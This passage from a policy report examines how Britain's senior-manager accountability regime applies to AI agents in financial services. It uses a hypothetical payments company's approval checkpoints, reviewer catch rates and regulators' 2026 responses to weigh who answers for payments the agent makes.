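The American penalties are the most severe, but the criminal offence covers only executives who certify a report they know to be false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried under the act, even though five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. An executive who never asked about a checkpoint's catch rate would have a decent defence to a charge that depends on knowledge. That defence is weaker under the British test, because not asking can itself be the failure.

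### Applying the regime to AI

Britain has no special rules on AI in finance, so regulators rely on the existing regime. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* explains that regulators considered making AI a prescribed responsibility, which a firm would have to give to one named executive. In 2023 they reported that most respondents to their consultation had said existing arrangements were enough.

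In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach. Among other things, it recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of 2026 on senior managers' accountability for harm caused by AI, as summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*.

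In their April replies, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the criticism and said that existing rules already applied, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked both regulators to do further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

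In July 2026 a review for the FCA by one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, found the framework sound where AI supports human decisions. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) notes that the senior managers' rules will stay as they are. But Health & Protection quotes Mills as saying that the framework was designed for "decisions made by people, approved by people". When an agent makes a payment that nobody approved, the senior manager can supervise only the agent and its limits, because there is no reviewer's decision to supervise.

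The FCA then published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October, with examples of good and bad practice. Several are directly relevant to approval checkpoints.

- **Understanding.** Senior managers need not master a model's technical detail, but must understand enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area, as Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports. They should own the risks from the design stage.
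- **Human review.** A person in the loop is an important safeguard, but firms should not lean on it too heavily. If people keep having to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it.
- **Suppliers.** Some firms had accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. This is close to what the PRA fined Abarca for.
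- **Timing.** Some firms had set up governance only after they had begun using the AI, which left nobody clearly responsible when problems appeared.

The guidance creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses, so it is hard to say how far it answers the committee. David Rundle complained that it sheds little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Executives will learn from it that oversight must be meaningful, but not whether a catch rate of 50% would be defensible. The FCA also plans a framework for AI agents in finance that would cover delegated authority and accountability, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports, and it wants firms to report significant near misses. In November it reminded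 firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of the legislation and reducing the number of roles that need advance approval, as part of a plan to halve the regime's burden on firms. The proposals kept the central duty on senior managers, so they would change little for whoever answers for an agent.

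### What would change at the payments company

The payments company should first decide whom to name. That person should control the agent's rules, the number of reviewers and the bonus scheme. The head of payments is an obvious choice but may have no say over how many reviewers the company hires. A named executive with no budget would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If three managers share control of the rules, reviewer numbers and bonuses, the company should name the executive they all report to, probably the chief operating officer.

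The statement of responsibilities could be short: "The chief operating officer answers for every payment the agent makes, whether or not a person reviewed it. The officer also answers for the rules that decide which payments go to a reviewer, for how many reviewers there are, and for the time, training and pay they get."

That person would then have to ask about the following.

The executive could set a trigger in advance, such as an investigation whenever reviewers refuse fewer than 36 of the roughly 60 seeded tests in a month. If the true catch rate stayed at 75%, chance alone would set off this trigger in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate fell to 50%, the trigger would start an investigation in about 92% of months. A fall to 60% would be missed in slightly more than half of months, so the executive should also look at several months together.

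**Staffing.** The executive should know how often the queue exceeded the two reviewers' limit of about 115 requests a day, what happened to the extra requests, and who covered when a reviewer was ill.

The executive should see every refusal that a manager reversed, along with the new evidence that justified the reversal. If a month passes without any refusals, the executive should ask why.

**Steps that nobody reviewed.** The executive should see how many copies of past frauds the sorting rules sent to a reviewer.

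An executive who asks for reassurance will usually get it. The TSB case suggests which answers to distrust.

| What Abarca relied on | The payments company's equivalent | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's letter saying it was confident | The agent vendor's published error rates | A test on the company's own past frauds |
| Contracts that followed the rules | A policy that reviewers must phone suppliers | The share of changed accounts with a recorded call |
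| Confirmations with tests outstanding | A manager's email saying that reviewers will cope after training | Seeded-test results from after the training |
| No reassessment after early failures | No new test after a near miss or a change of model | A dated retest, and a decision based on it |

The strongest proof of reasonable steps would be a decision the executive made despite its drawbacks for the business. Suppose the March tests fell below the trigger and, by the following week, the executive had capped the queue at 80 requests a day, accepted that some suppliers would be paid late, and told the board why. That record would be much better evidence than 12 monthly reports marked "noted".

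Reasonable steps do not have to prevent every loss. Even if reviewers catch 75% of the harmful requests in the sorted queue, the 325 or so harmful payments that get through each year without machine screening would cost roughly £1.6 million. The executive should give the board that figure, explain what reducing it would cost and record who accepted the remaining loss. At present, reviewers accept it by approving individual payments, without knowing the total.

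### Named executives outside finance

Other laws already make individual managers answerable. British directors can be prosecuted when their neglect leads to a health and safety offence by their company. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for its response to a demand for information. That manager commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the company complies. The EU's cyber-security directive, NIS2, requires the management bodies of important companies to approve and oversee their security measures, and allows those bodies to be held liable.

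Proposals and rules specific to AI mostly require less than a senior-manager regime does. A bill that Lord Holmes introduced in the House of Lords in 2023, and again in 2025, would require businesses that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible officer. It has not become law. US federal agencies must have a chief AI officer, who coordinates the agency's use of AI. Such an officer gives people someone to ask, but is a weak substitute for a senior-manager regime if the officer cannot change another department's staffing and faces no consequence when that department's checkpoint fails.

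### Do these regimes change conduct?

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the British regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator about a regime they had to follow, and an executive can sincerely feel more responsible without managing any better.

Regulators have taken little enforcement action against senior managers. In 2018 the two regulators together fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Commenting five years later on Abarca's fine, O'Connor still called action against an individual under the regime "relatively rare". Under Australia's earlier regime for banks, regulators investigated Westpac after a money-laundering scandal and closed the case in 2021 without acting against any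 executive. No regulator appears to have penalised a senior manager over an AI system.

A small number of cases, like a high approval rate, is ambiguous, because managers may be behaving well or regulators may be failing to catch them. Fines this rare should have little effect on anyone who considers only the expected cost. An executive earning £200,000 who was fined at Abarca's final rate would lose about £21,000. If the chance of that were one in 1,000 each year, the expected cost would be £21 a year, and hiring one more reviewer would cost the executive's department far more. Any deterrence probably comes from the threat to a career, since regulators can refuse to approve someone for their next job.

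The best research concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that after the act, American companies manipulated profits less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target, which are harder for an auditor to challenge. The act arrived alongside several other reforms and a wave of scandals, so nobody can attribute the shift to executives' signatures alone. But a payments executive judged only on seeded tests could respond in the same way, for instance by training reviewers on the types of fraud in the tests.

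### Objections

**The regime produces paperwork.** TSB is good evidence for this complaint. It had several layers of committees, outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, and a grid of questions for its executives, who signed attestations that were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph. The fine was for relying on an untested letter, which ought to make executives demand results instead of more letters, but lawyers can still advise them to collect both. The company could limit the paperwork by agreeing on a few measures and counting only documents that report a test, a number or a decision.

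**Blame will move down again.** Many American companies ask junior managers to sign "sub-certifications", which support the chief executive's signature under Sarbanes-Oxley. These can be useful if they make people report problems, but they can also create a list of people to blame. A payments executive could shift blame in the same way by making every reviewer certify each month that the queue was manageable. The British rules partly address this, because a manager who delegates work must still oversee it. The company should also bar the executive from using a reviewer's signature as evidence that the workload was reasonable, and let reviewers report overload to someone outside the executive's department.

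A senior manager's inability to understand the system is a serious problem if they must explain why a model made one particular decision, but a much smaller one if they must answer for an approval checkpoint. Anybody who can run a payments business can understand that reviewers refused 31 of 60 planted frauds. It is harder to judge whether the planted frauds resemble real ones, and the executive may need advice on that from someone who did not build the agent.

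**One executive may become the scapegoat.** Naming a single person can make a collective failure look like a personal one. TSB's board approved the migration, and Abarca shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager. But an executive can refuse to start the agent, demand more staff or take an objection to the board, which a clerk usually can't. This defence holds only if the executive has those powers, so the statement of responsibilities should list them next to the duties.

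### Above the reviewer, not in place of one

A senior-manager regime adds a person who answers for what the reviewer cannot control. Reviewers would keep the limited responsibility and the protections described earlier, and the executive would answer for whether their checks were possible and whether they worked. The regime can't replace frontline review, because an executive with hundreds of people to manage will not phone a supplier about a changed account. If the chief operating officer had to approve the 100 daily requests personally, the company would pay more for approvals that still involved no real checking.

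The arrangement matters most for the 1,900 steps that no person sees. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) raises the question of what happens to the British framework when the human in the loop disappears. At the payments company, the executive would then be the only individual answerable for the payment, and would be the one who chose to let the agent act alone. Penalising the executive would not return the client's £48,000, which the client would have to claim from the company.
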